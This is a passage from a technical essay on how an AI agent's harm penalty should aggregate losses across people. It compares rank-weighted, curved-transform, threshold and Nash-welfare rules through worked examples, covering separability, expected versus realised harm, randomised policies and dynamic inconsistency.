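Copying the group 50 times gives 50 poor people and 450 rich ones. The first judgment still applies by replication invariance, so we accept lowering the poor to 9 and raising the rich to 102. We also accept, by the second judgment, raising one poor person from 9 to 14 and lowering each rich person from 102 to 101.5. Sharing those 5 units equally among all the poor is no worse, by the Pigou-Dalton principle, and leaves each of them with 9.1. After five rounds of raising and sharing, the poor have 9.5 and the rich have 99.5. We accepted every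 step, but everybody has half a unit less than at the start.

The same argument works for other amounts, with a different number of copies and rounds. Each rule in this comparison avoids the contradiction by violating one of the judgments. The sum, Gini weights, the mean of the worst tenth and squared losses violate the second, while maximin and leximin violate the first.

Halving weights violate replication invariance. If one of two people loses 10, the penalty is 6.67, which is better than a loss of 7 for both. But if we double the population, so that two of four people lose 10, the penalty rises to 8, which is worse than a loss of 7 for all four. The same weights give the worst off more priority as the population grows, and with ten copies they are nearly equivalent to maximin.

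Asheim and Zuber work out which weights of this kind satisfy versions of both judgments. The second weight must be above zero, and every weight must be at least some fixed fraction of the sum of all later weights. Geometric weights meet both conditions, but the weights 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on fail the second, even though their total is finite and a lone victim's loss gets more than 60% of it. If 1,000 people are in Jones's position, freeing one of them removes a loss only from the thousandth place, which has a weight of one millionth. The later places have a combined weight about a thousand times as large, so the small losses of a big enough audience outweigh the rescue.

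The rules that qualify share the drawback shown in Tarsney and Thomas's example. Asheim and Zuber acknowledge that a slight gain for the worst-off person can justify a large loss for many better-off people if enough others rank between them and the worst-off person.

Fleurbaey's *Whither Social Choice?* lists two ways to avoid maximin here. One is to give up replication invariance and use a generalized Gini rule. The ordinary Gini weights satisfy replication invariance, so the weights in this rule have to depend on places in the list instead. The other is to assume a limited population and make the rule strongly averse to inequality. In Jones's case, a designer who is sure the audience will never exceed a hundred million could use an exponent slightly above 4.

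A more radical option is to give up transitivity, the requirement that if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, then X is better than Z. Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Vallentyne, in *On the possibility of non-aggregative priority for the worst off*, explore whether the worse off can have some priority without having absolute priority, and Sakamoto lists their approach among the nontransitive methods. Most people would agree that enough losses of 5 outweigh one loss of 10, that enough losses of 2.5 outweigh those, and so on. Transitivity then implies that enough losses of 0.1 outweigh Jones's, and giving it up avoids that conclusion. But an agent that minimizes a penalty can't give up transitivity, because it compares plans by comparing numbers.

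Halving weights break this chain at the second step. Six losses of 5.1 outweigh one loss of 10, but in a large population those six losses have a penalty of about 5.02, and no number of 2.6 losses can produce a larger one.

There is also a practical argument for counting how many people are harmed. If 1,000 people each have one accident like Jones's, an agent that judges every accident separately, with halving weights or maximin, cuts the broadcast 1,000 times. Each person then loses 100 in total, but would have lost only 10 if every victim had been left to wait. An agent avoids this if it compares whole policies and applies the same weights to each person's accumulated losses. So ignoring numbers seems wrong partly because the harms are being judged one at a time.

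### What people say about such cases

Sakamoto cites several experiments, by Alex Voorhoeve and others, as evidence that people want to balance the interests of majorities and minorities. One, a questionnaire about incomes, asked about taking £1 from people with £50,000 to help someone with £10,000, and about taking £1 from one person so that richer people could gain £100 each. A majority of respondents rejected both absolute priority for the worst off and sacrificing the worst off for small gains to many well-off people. So most people seem to hold both of the judgments that lead to the contradiction.

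The questionnaire also asked how many people would have to gain before the £1 loss became acceptable. In about 23% of the answers, one person was enough. About 45% of the answers were less than a tenth of the median, and 36% were more than ten times the median. No single exponent or discount factor could match judgments that differ this much. Small changes in income are also a poor guide to severe harm. In another experiment that Sakamoto cites, Schumacher and colleagues found that people were insensitive to group size in games where a few benefit and many bear the costs. That could reflect Scanlon's principle, or just a failure to think about the numbers.

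### Counting shares of the population instead of heads

Sakamoto asks how much aggregation is compatible with protecting the worst off, and distinguishes two principles. Quantitative aggregation requires that one person's small loss be acceptable if at least m people gain substantially, where m is a fixed number, such as 1,000, that does not depend on the size of the population. Ratio aggregation requires this only if a large enough share of the population gains.

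Quantitative aggregation is incompatible with the protection, even without replication invariance or the Pigou-Dalton principle. In a large enough population, the rich can make the poor better off one at a time, with a tiny loss to every rich person each time. Separate groups of m rich people can then gain from a series of small losses imposed on each poor person. Sakamoto chooses the numbers so that everyone ends up worse off, although every step is acceptable under the two principles.

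Ratio aggregation is compatible with the protection, but only if we give up replication invariance. Sakamoto also proves that replication invariance, impartiality and the Pareto principle imply leximin when combined with a stronger form of the protection, one with no limits on how poor the beneficiary or how rich the others must be.

Rank-discounted rules fail even ratio aggregation. In Sakamoto's example, a million people all have a welfare of 100, and each person counts 1/1.01 times as much as the next worse-off person. The rule rejects an alternative that would lower one person to 90, leave 999 people at 100 and raise the remaining 999,000 to 300. Sakamoto applies a square root to welfare first, but the result is the same without it. Without the square root, the one person's loss counts 10, while the gains of 200 for 99.9% of the population count less than 1 in total, because 1,000 people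 are worse off than anyone who gains.

At the same discount factor, a loss of 0.1 for everyone outweighed Jones's loss of 10 once there were at least 464 people. This case differs because the small losses also fell on the heavily weighted places near the top of the list. Under this rule, the result depends almost entirely on what happens to the first thousand people in the ranking.

Sakamoto's own proposal combines the average with a fixed level of welfare θ, similar to a poverty line:

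score = (1 − λ) × average welfare − λ × total shortfall below θ

Suppose λ is 0.2 and everyone starts 1 unit above θ. If the agent makes Jones wait, Jones ends up 9 units below θ, and the score falls by 0.2 × 9 + 0.8 × 10/n, which is always more than 1.8. If the agent cuts the broadcast, everyone stays above θ and the score falls by 0.08. The agent therefore frees Jones, however large the audience is. It can still accept a small loss for one person if a large share of the population gains enough, because those gains raise the average.

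This formula is a curved transform with a single bend at θ, and it uses no ranks. The bend gets sharper as the population grows. At λ = 0.2, a unit of welfare below θ counts 2.25 times as much as a unit above it with 5 people, 26 times as much with 100, and about 250,000 times as much with a million. The designer can protect Jones from an audience of any size by adjusting the curve to the number of people, which no fixed curve can do. The designer then needs an accurate list of bystanders, as with Gini weights.

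The threshold θ must also be chosen carefully. If everyone starts only 0.05 above θ, cutting the broadcast pushes them all slightly below it, and the small losses outweigh Jones's once 196 or more people bear them. Shortfalls below θ add up, so if everyone starts at θ, one loss of 10 has the same score as ten losses of 1. This is a serious gap in a penalty meant to discourage concentrated harm. Sakamoto suggests a variant that applies a concave function to welfare below the threshold, which would close the gap, and another that replaces the average with a rank-weighted one.

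The formula can also favor an outcome in which one person suffers terribly so that everyone else gains. Sakamoto names this problem after Omelas, the fictional city whose happiness depends on one person's misery. With λ = 0.2 and θ = 0, the formula ranks an outcome where one person has −100 and everyone else has 200 above one where that person has 0 and everyone else has 100. An upper limit on how much each person's welfare can add to the average would prevent this, but then even large gains for people who are already well off would count for almost nothing. Sakamoto responds that human well-being probably has limits, that real policies seldom produce such large gains for the majority from one person's sacrifice, and that suitable parameters may avoid the problem. In this example, any λ above one half is enough.

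## When an unaffected person changes the choice

Under Gini weights, adding bystanders who lose nothing can change which plan an agent chooses. The choice can also change when the group stays the same. Suppose Ann loses 10 and Ben 2 under plan C, while Ann loses 8 and Ben 7 under plan D. A third bystander, Eve, loses the same amount under both plans, perhaps because the agent harmed her on an earlier errand. For three people, the Gini weights are (5, 3, 1)/9 and the halving weights are (4, 2, 1)/7. The table omits the divisors, which don't affect the comparison.

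| Eve's loss | Gini weights, C and D | Halving weights, C and D | Squared losses, C and D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56 and 61 | 44 and 46 | 104 and 113 |
| 4.5 | 65.5 and 65.5 | 51 and 50.5 | 124.25 and 133.25 |
| 7.5 | 74.5 and 69.5 | 57 and 54 | 160.25 and 169.25 |
| 12 | 92 and 91 | 70 and 71 | 248 and 257 |

With Gini weights, the agent chooses plan C if Eve loses nothing (a penalty of 56 against 61) and plan D if she loses 12 (91 against 92), although her loss is the same under both plans. Rank weights therefore violate separability, the principle that people whose welfare is the same under two options do not affect which option is better.

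Plan D reduces Ann's loss by 2 units and increases Ben's by 5, so it is better only if a unit of Ann's loss counts more than 2.5 times as much as a unit of Ben's. If Eve loses nothing, Ann and Ben are in the top two places, where the weights are 5 and 3. The ratio is 1.67, so plan D is worse. If Eve loses 12, she takes the top place, and Ann and Ben move to the next two, where the weights are 3 and 1. The ratio is then 3, so plan D is better.

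With halving weights, each weight is half the one before it, so the agent makes the same choice whether Eve loses more than both of the other two or less than both. Her loss can change the choice only when it falls between theirs. In that case, the agent chooses plan D if she loses between 4 and 9.5.

A rule that transforms each person's loss separately and adds the results cannot behave like this. It compares f(10) + f(2) + f(Eve's loss) with f(8) + f(7) + f(Eve's loss), and Eve's term cancels. To match the Gini choices, f(10) + f(2) would have to be both smaller and larger than f(8) + f(7). Squaring the losses favors plan C and cubing them favors plan D (855 against 1,008), but Eve's loss doesn't affect either choice.

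Eve's loss can affect the choice again if the designer takes the root to keep the penalty in the same units as the losses. The sum of squares is always 9 higher under plan D, but the power mean with p = 2 is 0.25 higher if Eve loses nothing and only 0.16 higher if she loses 12. If plan D earns 0.2 more task reward and the caring coefficient is 1, the agent chooses plan C when Eve loses nothing and plan D when she loses 12. So the root preserves separability between plans with the same task reward, but not when the agent weighs harm against task reward.

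### Should Eve's loss matter?

Critics of rank weighting say that a conflict between Ann and Ben concerns only Ann and Ben. They also make the practical objection that rank weighting requires more information. With a sum of transforms, the agent needs only four numbers to choose between plans C and D. With rank weights, it also needs to know what everyone else has lost, and when Eve's loss is near 4.5, a small error in estimating it can change which plan the agent chooses for Ann and Ben. *Can Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings Show Compassion for Both Relative Inequality* (Sakamoto, 2021) offers ease of computation as a modest practical reason for accepting separability.

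With Gini weights, the penalty is the expected larger loss of two people drawn at random, so we can calculate each bystander's effect on the choice. Multiplying the penalty by n² gives the sum of the larger loss over all ordered pairs of people. On this scale, Ann and Ben's losses alone favor plan D by 1. Each bystander who loses 2 or less adds 6 in favor of plan C. This contribution falls to zero for a bystander who loses 5, becomes 4 in favor of plan D for losses between 7 and 8, and returns to zero at 10.

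If there are 98 other bystanders and most lose nothing, the agent would switch to plan D only if at least 59 of them lost between 7 and 8 instead. One unaffected person therefore rarely changes the choice in a large group, but the agent still needs to know roughly how the losses are distributed.

Defenders reply that fairness concerns a person's position relative to others, so whether Ben has got off lightly depends partly on what happened to Eve. For three people, nine times the Gini-weighted penalty equals three times the total loss plus the three gaps between pairs of people. Plan D's total loss is 3 higher than plan C's whatever Eve loses, which adds 9. If Eve loses nothing, plan D reduces the sum of the gaps from 20 to 16, too little to offset that 9. If she loses 12, plan D reduces the sum from 20 to 10, which is more than enough. Plan C would then leave Ben almost unharmed while the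 other two lost 12 and 10.

The designer's choice of baseline affects this dispute. If the baseline is the outcome of the agent doing nothing at the current step, Eve's earlier loss no longer counts and the agent chooses plan C. But with that baseline, the agent also has no reason to avoid harming the same person twice.

The dispute also affects how designers should ask people about harm. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) calls a priority inseparable at a comparison if the better option changes from one context to another. It argues that realistic priorities can be inseparable to the greatest possible degree. If people's views about harm are like this, asking them to choose between losses of (10, 2) and (8, 7) without mentioning Eve won't reveal which plan they would prefer if they knew about her.

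### The conditions behind each family

Suppose there are at least three people and the rule is continuous, so that its ranking doesn't jump when welfare changes slightly. If the rule also satisfies the Pareto principle, impartiality and separability, it must rank outcomes by applying the same transform to each person's welfare and adding the results. Adding the Pigou-Dalton principle makes the transform concave.

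The generalized Gini family satisfies a weaker condition, rank-separability. If someone has the same loss and the same place in the list under both plans, changing that loss doesn't affect the choice unless it changes their place. Eve's loss can therefore vary between 0 and 2, where she is always last, or take any value from 10 up, where she is always first, without affecting the choice. Moving her from last to first can change it.

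Sakamoto credits Ebert with proving that a ranking must use rank weights if it satisfies impartiality, the Pareto and Pigou-Dalton principles, continuity, rank-separability and cardinal full comparability. The last condition requires the ranking to stay the same when everyone's welfare is multiplied by the same positive number or increased by the same amount.

Weymark derived the same family using the axiom on separate sources of income. The axiom applies only if people rank in the same order under every source. It doesn't cover Eve's loss of 12 because she ranks first under that loss, while Ann ranks first under the harm from plans C and D.

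Few rules remain if full separability replaces rank-separability. Gevers and Deschamps (1978), in *Leximin and utilitarian rules*, proved that under cardinal full comparability, any rule that satisfies separability, impartiality, the Pareto principle and minimal equity must be either leximin or a utilitarian rule that follows the plain sum whenever the totals differ. Minimal equity requires, roughly, that the rule not always side with the better-off person in a conflict between two people.

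A continuous rule that satisfies separability must rank outcomes by a sum of transformed harms. Ebert's results on powers and exponentials imply that, of these rules, only the plain sum keeps its ranking both when every harm is multiplied by the same positive number and when the same number is added to every harm. Leximin also keeps its ranking under both changes, but it isn't continuous.

Sakamoto describes this as a kind of impossibility theorem, because the sum doesn't depend on distribution and leximin doesn't depend on totals. One way out is to give up separability, which allows rank weights. But Sakamoto also argues that the usual invariance conditions fail to distinguish a change of units from a real change in welfare. Under these conditions, incomes of 100 and 500 yen count as larger than incomes of 1 and 5 dollars, although at 100 yen to the dollar they are the same. A rule that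 converts yen into dollars before applying a curved transform gives the same ranking in both currencies, so a change of currency is no reason to reject such transforms.

Losses also have a natural zero, the baseline. In *Social Welfare Functionals and Interpersonal Comparability*, d'Aspremont and Gevers (2001) discuss scales with a fixed zero, on which one amount can meaningfully be called twice another. They note that such ratios are hard to interpret when some amounts are positive and others negative, as when one business unit makes a profit and another a loss. Counting gains as zero loss avoids mixed signs.

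If the baseline is fixed, adding 10 to every loss means everyone is harmed more, and a designer may reasonably want this to affect the ranking. The ranking then only needs to stay the same when every loss is multiplied by the same positive number, and it does when losses are squared or cubed. The theorem therefore gives little reason to prefer rank weights for losses, unless the designer is unsure where the baseline should be.

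### An argument for the Nash product

Mandal and Gan (2023), in *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning*, propose four axioms for choosing among policies that affect several people. Each person has their own reward function, with rewards between 0 and 1, and the person's value is their expected total reward. The axioms are:

- **Pareto optimality:** a policy that gives someone a higher value and nobody a lower one has a higher score.
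- **Anonymity:** exchanging people's reward functions leaves the score unchanged.
- **Continuity:** if a policy scores between two others, some mixture of those two has the same score. The mixture averages how often they take each action in each state.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives with neutrality:** the choice between two policies depends only on the ratio of each person's value under one to their value under the other.

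Minimum welfare (the maximin rule) fails Pareto optimality and the ratio axiom. If its weights are positive and strictly decreasing, generalized Gini welfare fails only the ratio axiom. Nash welfare satisfies all four axioms. Mandal and Gan prove that if every state offers at least four actions, any measure that satisfies all four axioms ranks policies in the same order as Nash welfare.

The counterexample uses two people and two policies. Per step, the first policy gives each person 0.5, and the second gives them 0.75 and 0.375. With Gini weights of 3/4 on the lower value and 1/4 on the higher, the first policy scores 0.5 and the second 0.469. Multiplying the second person's rewards by 4 changes the values to (0.5, 2) and (0.75, 1.5), and the scores to 0.875 and 0.938. The choice reverses, although the ratio between each person's values under the two policies stays the same. Nash welfare,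 which doesn't need a common unit, ranks the second policy higher in both cases.

(Mandal and Gan use a separate example for weights of exactly 2/3 and 1/3, but as printed it doesn't produce a reversal. Their original example does if the second person's rewards are multiplied by 2 in one case and by 10 in the other.)

Taking logarithms shows why only the product satisfies the axioms. Multiplying one person's values by a constant adds a constant to their logarithms, and the ratio axiom requires the ranking to stay the same even if the constant differs from person to person. Together with continuity and Pareto optimality, this leads to ranking policies by a weighted sum of logarithms. Anonymity makes the weights equal, and an equally weighted sum ranks policies in the same order as the product.

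The ratio axiom in effect rules out comparing the size of one person's gain with another's. The plain sum and the sum of squares also fail it, although both are separable. Rank weights fail the axiom because they require a common unit, which is a different weakness from the one in Eve's case. Someone who believes that people's losses are comparable has little reason to accept the axiom. Nash welfare also gives the worst off only a weak guarantee. Mandal and Gan show that it gives each of n people at least 1/n of what they would get under the maximin policy, and that no better general guarantee is possible. In a group of five, someone could therefore get only close to a fifth of what maximin would have given them.

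The axioms suit losses even less. If someone loses nothing under a plan, the ratio may be undefined. If all losses are positive, the ratio axiom and anonymity imply that halving Ann's loss exactly makes up for doubling Ben's. An agent would have to be indifferent between losses of (100, 1) and (50, 2), although the second plan reduces Ann's loss by 50 and increases Ben's by only 1.

With the Pareto axiom reversed so that lower losses are better, the axioms lead to a rule that minimizes the product of the losses. This rule would rank losses of (9, 1) as better than (5, 5), because their product is 9 rather than 25, and would therefore favor concentrated harm.

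The original version of Nash's rule avoids this problem because it doesn't apply to harm. d'Aspremont and Gevers define it relative to a status quo, and only for options that leave everyone better off than the status quo does. If the status quo is the baseline for harm, the rule doesn't rank any plan that harms someone. A designer could apply the product to the welfare people have left, but that brings back the problems with negative returns and an arbitrary zero.

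### What people accept when asked

Both rank weights and curved transforms normally satisfy the Pigou-Dalton principle, but many people disagree with it in some cases. Aymeric and Magdalou (2024) give an example with four people whose incomes are 1, 2, 5 and 6. If the person with 5 gives one unit to the person with 2, the gap between them narrows, but the poorest person falls further behind the next poorest and the richest gives nothing. Someone who cares about relative positions may not regard the result as more equal. The defenders use this reasoning to argue for counting Eve, but it is also an objection to rank weights, because the transfer counts as an improvement under any strictly falling weights.

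Aymeric and Magdalou tested such judgments in January 2021 in an online experiment with 1,028 people chosen to represent the French population. Respondents compared lists of five incomes before and after a one-unit transfer from a richer person to a poorer one, and said which list was less unequal. Each person answered 40 of these questions and four test questions in which one list gave everyone the same income. Only 448 people answered all four test questions correctly.

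| Transfer of one unit | Less unequal | No difference | More unequal |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the richest to the poorest | 67% | 25% | 8% |
| To the poorest, but not from the richest | 59% | 29% | 12% |
| From the richest, but not to the poorest | 52% | 34% | 14% |
| Between two people in the middle | 39% | 42% | 18% |

These figures are for the 448. Among all respondents, only 38% of answers across the four kinds of transfer were that inequality had fallen. Aymeric and Magdalou write in their summary that up to 60% of respondents reject standard transfers, but this appears to include people who saw no difference. That answer is consistent with the weak form of the Pigou-Dalton principle, which requires only that a transfer not make things worse. Among the 448, about 80% of the answers about transfers in the middle fit this weak form.

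Aymeric and Magdalou compare five earlier studies with students, which found a similar pattern using incomes of 2, 5, 9, 20 and 30. Between 54% and 80% of students agreed that a transfer from the richest person to the poorest reduced inequality, but only 33% to 58% agreed when the person with 9 gave one unit to the person with 5. At most 26% followed the transfer principle in every question.

Aymeric and Magdalou then fitted two models to each of the 448 respondents' answers. One added up incomes after raising them to a power, and the other was the extended Gini rule, whose single parameter corresponds to the number of random draws and equals 2 for Gini weights. The extended Gini model fitted better for about 70% of respondents and the power model for just under 20%. The median parameter was 2.04 or 2.23, depending on the estimation method, which is close to the Gini value of 2.

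Individuals varied much more. With one method, the middle half of the estimates ran from 1.31 to 6.31. Applied to losses, those values would make plans A and B tie anywhere from s = 2.5 to s = 7.6. When Aymeric and Magdalou estimated each weight separately, instead of assuming a one-parameter formula, only 10% to 36% of respondents had weights consistent with the Pigou-Dalton principle. About 76% met a looser condition, under which any group counted up from the worst-off person has at least its proportionate share of the total weight. Gini weights therefore describe the median respondent well but most individuals poorly.

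The better fit of the extended Gini model is some evidence that people look at relative positions, as defenders of rank weights say. The acceptance rates alone are weaker evidence, because a curved transform also implies that a transfer between two similar incomes makes little difference. The experiment also did not ask people to accept a larger total loss for the sake of equality, as plan D does. Total income was the same in every pair of lists, and people were asked which list was less unequal, not which was better.

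## Expected harm or realised harm: choosing the victim by lottery

The outcome of every plan so far has been certain. Suppose now that one of two bystanders, Ann or Ben, has to lose 10, and the agent can either pick Ann or flip a coin. The weights are 2/3 and 1/3. If the agent picks Ann, the penalty is 2/3 × 10 = 6.67.

If the agent flips a coin to choose which of two people loses 10, the penalty depends on whether the designer averages over the outcomes before or after applying the weights. Averaging first gives each person an expected loss of 5, and applying the weights to (5, 5) gives a penalty of 5. Applying the weights first gives a penalty of 6.67 for either outcome, (10, 0) or (0, 10), so the average penalty is 6.67. Averaging first therefore rewards the agent for randomising over its victims, although one person bears the whole loss however the coin lands.

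The plain sum is 10 whether it is applied to expected or realised losses, but the choice matters for curved transforms. With squares, the coin flip has a penalty of 25 + 25 = 50 on expected losses and 100 on realised losses. The table adds two more plans.

| Plan | Rank weights, expected losses | Rank weights, realised losses | Squares, expected losses | Squares, realised losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
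| Ann loses 10 | 6.67 | 6.67 | 100 | 100 |
| A coin decides whether Ann or Ben loses 10 | 5 | 6.67 | 50 | 100 |
| A coin decides whether both lose 10 or neither does | 5 | 5 | 50 | 100 |
| Both lose 5 | 5 | 5 | 50 | 50 |

No column gives all four plans different penalties. On expected losses, the last three plans get equal penalties under each rule. On realised losses, rank weights give lower penalties to plans in which Ann and Ben always lose the same amount, but they add no penalty for the risk the two share. Squares do penalise that risk, but they give the first three plans equal penalties because they average each person's term separately. If the designer takes the root in each outcome before averaging, squares behave like rank weights here, with penalties of 7.07, 7.07, 5 and 5.

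### Which penalty is larger

Jensen's inequality settles which of the two penalties is larger. Because rank-weighted and squared penalties are both convex, it gives

penalty on expected losses ≤ average penalty on realised losses

A rank-weighted penalty is the largest weighted sum of losses that any assignment of the weights to people can produce. With expected losses, one assignment has to cover every outcome, whereas with realised losses the assignment can change with the outcome, so the heaviest weight always falls on the actual victim. The penalty on realised losses is therefore, on average, at least as large as the penalty on expected losses. The two are equal if people's losses come in the same order in every outcome.

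If an agent's average penalty on realised losses is 3, its penalty on expected losses is therefore at most 3. A penalty of 3 on expected losses doesn't guarantee that the average penalty on realised losses is also at most 3. The inequality reverses for welfare levels, so the average welfare score is at most the score of the average welfare levels.

With n people, a rank-weighted penalty is at least the total loss divided by n and at most w₁ times the total loss, so the realised penalty is at most n × w₁ times the expected one. For Ann and Ben this limit is 4/3, which the coin flip reaches. For Gini weights the limit is always below 2, but for halving weights it is 2.58 with five people and about 50 with a hundred. The choice between expected and realised harm therefore matters most for the weights that best protect a lone victim.

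### What each method gets wrong

A lottery can remove that protection. If the agent draws plan A's victim at random from the five bystanders, each bystander's expected loss is 2, and so is the penalty under any rank weights, including maximin. The agent then prefers this lottery to plan B whenever s is above 2, as it would under the plain sum. A curved transform f gives the same result, because the totals are 5 × f(2) for the lottery and 5 × f(s) for plan B. If the designer applies the rule to realised losses instead, the earlier thresholds still apply.

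The agent may even accept a larger harm in order to use a lottery. If the victim of the coin flip would lose 13, the penalty on expected losses is 6.5. This is still below the 6.67 for picking Ann, who would lose 10, so the agent flips the coin.

Penalising realised losses leads to a different mistake. Suppose the agent can also choose an option in which Ann and Ben each lose 6. It prefers this to the original coin flip because the penalty is 6 rather than 6.67. But each person's expected loss rises from 5 to 6, so both would prefer the coin flip if they go by expected losses. The plain sum avoids both mistakes, which is a point in its favor.

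The second method also gives the same penalty to flipping a coin and always picking Ann, perhaps because she comes first in the agent's list. Most people would consider the coin fairer. A designer can fix this by giving the penalty on expected losses a small weight. With a weight of 10%, the penalty for the coin flip falls to 6.5, while the penalty for picking Ann stays at 6.67.

### Two papers that disagree

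In their work on Nash welfare, Fan and colleagues maximize expected welfare, which corresponds to averaging the penalty on realised losses. They don't want to call a policy fair if it is unfair in every episode and only evens out across many. In their example, one policy gives two people returns of (1, 0) or (0, 1) with equal probability, and another always gives each person slightly less than 0.5. The first policy has the higher Nash welfare on expected returns, but its Nash welfare is zero in every episode, so maximizing expected welfare selects the second.

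*Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning*, from August 2026, takes the opposite side. It argues that maximizing expected welfare can't guarantee fairness because the welfare function is nonlinear, so the agent should maximize the welfare of expected returns. This argument is weak because nonlinearity explains why the two objectives differ but doesn't show which one is fair, and Fan and colleagues start from the same fact. A better reason would be that a fair lottery gives everyone an equal chance, and that people who know only their chances would agree to it.

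The 2026 paper also argues that the best action generally depends on the rewards people have received so far. This is true for realised returns, but for expected returns it seems to conflict with a proof in *Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning* that an agent allowed to randomise can act optimally using only its current state (and, in a task of fixed length, the number of steps remaining). Memory can still help an agent that isn't allowed to randomise, because it lets the agent alternate whom it favours.

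The considerate reward of Alamdari and colleagues falls between the two positions. It uses the state the agent actually leaves behind, but applies F to the returns that others can expect from that state. Suppose F uses the weights 2/3 and 1/3. If the agent flips a coin and then breaks Ann's or Ben's tools, a harm of 10, the penalty is 6.67. If it leaves a hazard that will later break Ann's or Ben's tools with equal probability, the penalty is 5. The agent therefore has an incentive to finish before anyone knows who the victim is. To remove this incentive, a designer has to simulate what happens after the agent finishes and apply the weights to each simulated outcome.

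### One decision or many

The disagreement matters less when the same people face many small lotteries. Suppose the agent runs n errands, and each causes a loss of 10/n to either Ann or Ben, chosen by a separate coin flip. The penalty on expected losses is 5 for every n. The table shows the average penalty on their total losses after all n errands.

| Errands | Loss per errand | Average penalty on realised losses |
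|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 6.67 |
| 2 | 5 | 5.83 |
| 10 | 1 | 5.41 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 5.13 |

Over a hundred errands, luck largely evens out, so expected losses are a good guide to what happens to each person. For repeated decisions, a designer can therefore simplify planning by applying the weights to expected losses, with little drawback. Realised losses are the better measure when there is only one errand and the harm is irreversible, such as a death or the loss of a home, because no later draw can make up for it.

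Repeating a lottery evens out realised harm only if the draws are independent and the same people are in each one. A delivery robot that injures one stranger a year makes the same decision many times, but it injures a different person each time, and other people's good luck does not offset that person's injury. A designer should therefore treat those injuries as one-off harms.

On realised losses, the agent can also do better than flipping coins. In the two-errand case, it can harm Ann first and Ben second, which always leaves losses of (5, 5) and a penalty of 5, but it has to remember whom it harmed last time. Fan and colleagues give the example of an assistant that buys dessert for a household whose members like different things, and should choose this week's dessert based on who got their favorite last week. They add that for Nash welfare, policies without such memory can fall far short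 of the best possible score as the number of people grows.

Planning is also harder when the objective uses realised outcomes. Fan and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions in computer science, no efficient method can get arbitrarily close to the highest expected Nash welfare, even when the result of every action is certain. Their proof uses an agent that hands out indivisible items one at a time. If the objective used expected returns instead, the agent could split an item by giving each person a chance of getting it, and an efficient method could find the best policy.

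Rank weights have a similar problem. Suppose five unavoidable losses of 8, 7, 6, 5 and 4 have to fall on Ann or Ben. If the weights apply to expected losses, the agent can flip a coin for each loss, which gives Ann and Ben an expected loss of 15 each. If they apply to realised losses, the agent has to find the even split, which gives one person 8 and 7 and the other 6, 5 and 4. Finding such a split is the partition problem, and no known method solves it quickly for every long list of large numbers.

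### When the best policy is random

Under a plain sum, at least one of the best policies always takes a fixed action in each state. This no longer holds when the agent applies a fair rule to expected returns. The simplest example by Cousins and colleagues has one state and two actions, each worth 1 to a different person and nothing to the other. Always taking the same action leaves one person with nothing. Under maximin, the only best stationary policy (one that ignores the past) takes each action with probability 1/2. With weights of 2/3 on the worse-off person and 1/3 on the better-off, that policy scores 1/2 per step, while always taking the same action scores 1/3.

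A good compromise, if one exists, is better than randomising. When Cousins and colleagues add a third action worth 2/3 to both people, the best policy always takes it. Similarly, a coin flip over who loses 10 gives each person an expected loss of 5, so it is best on expected losses only if the agent has no way to make both people lose less than 5 each.

*Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning* proves that some stationary random policy is always at least as good as every other policy, including those with memory. Everyone's expected return depends only on how often the agent takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted. A stationary random policy can match any such set of frequencies.

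When the penalty applies to realised losses, however, the agent never needs to randomise. A random policy's average penalty is then an average over the deterministic plans it might turn out to follow, so at least one of those plans does at least as well, though following it may require memory.

Perny and Weng, in *On Finding Compromise Solutions in Multiobjective Markov Decision Processes*, tested how much this matters on a simulated grid where every move earns two kinds of reward. They made the problem hard by adding 5 to one randomly chosen reward for each action in the first state, so that every fixed policy gave lopsided results. A weighted sum also gave lopsided results, while minimizing the larger of the two shortfalls from the ideal, with random policies allowed, always gave balanced ones. Their scores were expected returns, though, so a balanced score could still mean that only one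 of the two rewards got the bonus of 5 in each run.

Random policies are also hard to audit. As Cousins and colleagues point out, nobody can tell from a single action whether the agent is acting fairly, since the best policy takes each action some of the time. If the agent harms Ann today, she would need to know the odds it gave her, and she can learn almost nothing about those odds from one outcome. An inspector could ask for the probabilities or look at a long record of decisions.

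### A plan that stops being best halfway

Fair policies can also depend on where the agent starts. *Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning* shows this with an example adapted from *A Compromise Programming Approach to Multiobjective Markov Decision Processes* (Ogryczak, Perny and Weng, 2013). The example has three states, two people and weights of 5/9 and 4/9. The best policy from the first state chooses "up" twice, but an agent that starts in the second state does better by choosing "down" there.

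Another three-state example, by Cousins and colleagues, makes the cause easy to see. They use gains and maximin, but the same policies are best for losses with weights of 5/9 and 4/9, because the total never changes:

- In state 1, Ann loses 3 whatever the agent does.
- In state 2, Ben loses 3 instead.
- Both lead to state 3, where the agent stays for good and has to make either Ann or Ben lose 1 at every step.

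With a discount factor of 0.9, the losses in state 3 add up to 9 measured from state 1 and 10 measured from state 3 itself. The table gives the penalty on expected losses for several policies.

| Chance that Ann bears each loss in state 3 | Penalty seen from state 1 | Penalty seen from state 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.33 | 5.56 |
| 1/3 | 6 | 5.19 |
| 1/2 | 6.17 | 5 |
| 1 | 6.67 | 5.56 |

An agent that starts in state 1 should harm Ann a third of the time. Her expected loss is then 3 + 3 = 6, the same as Ben's. An agent that starts in state 2 should harm her two thirds of the time, and one that starts in state 3 should harm her half the time. No single policy for state 3 is best from every start. If the first loss is 9 or more, the agent should put all the later losses on the other person. (The paper prints this limit as γ/(γ − 1), which is negative. It should be γ/(1 − γ).)

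The agent may also abandon its own plan for the same reason. In state 1, it plans to harm Ann a third of the time. Once it reaches state 3, it may consider only the losses still to come, and harming her half the time then seems better. If it switches, the penalty calculated from the start rises from 6 to 6.17. Decision theorists call this dynamic inconsistency. It violates the Bellman principle that the rest of an optimal plan is still optimal from whatever state the agent has reached, and most planning methods rely on this principle. The principle also fails when the agent ranks regrets, as Ogryczak, Perny and Weng show in *On Minimizing Ordered Weighted Regrets in Multiobjective Markov Decision Processes*.

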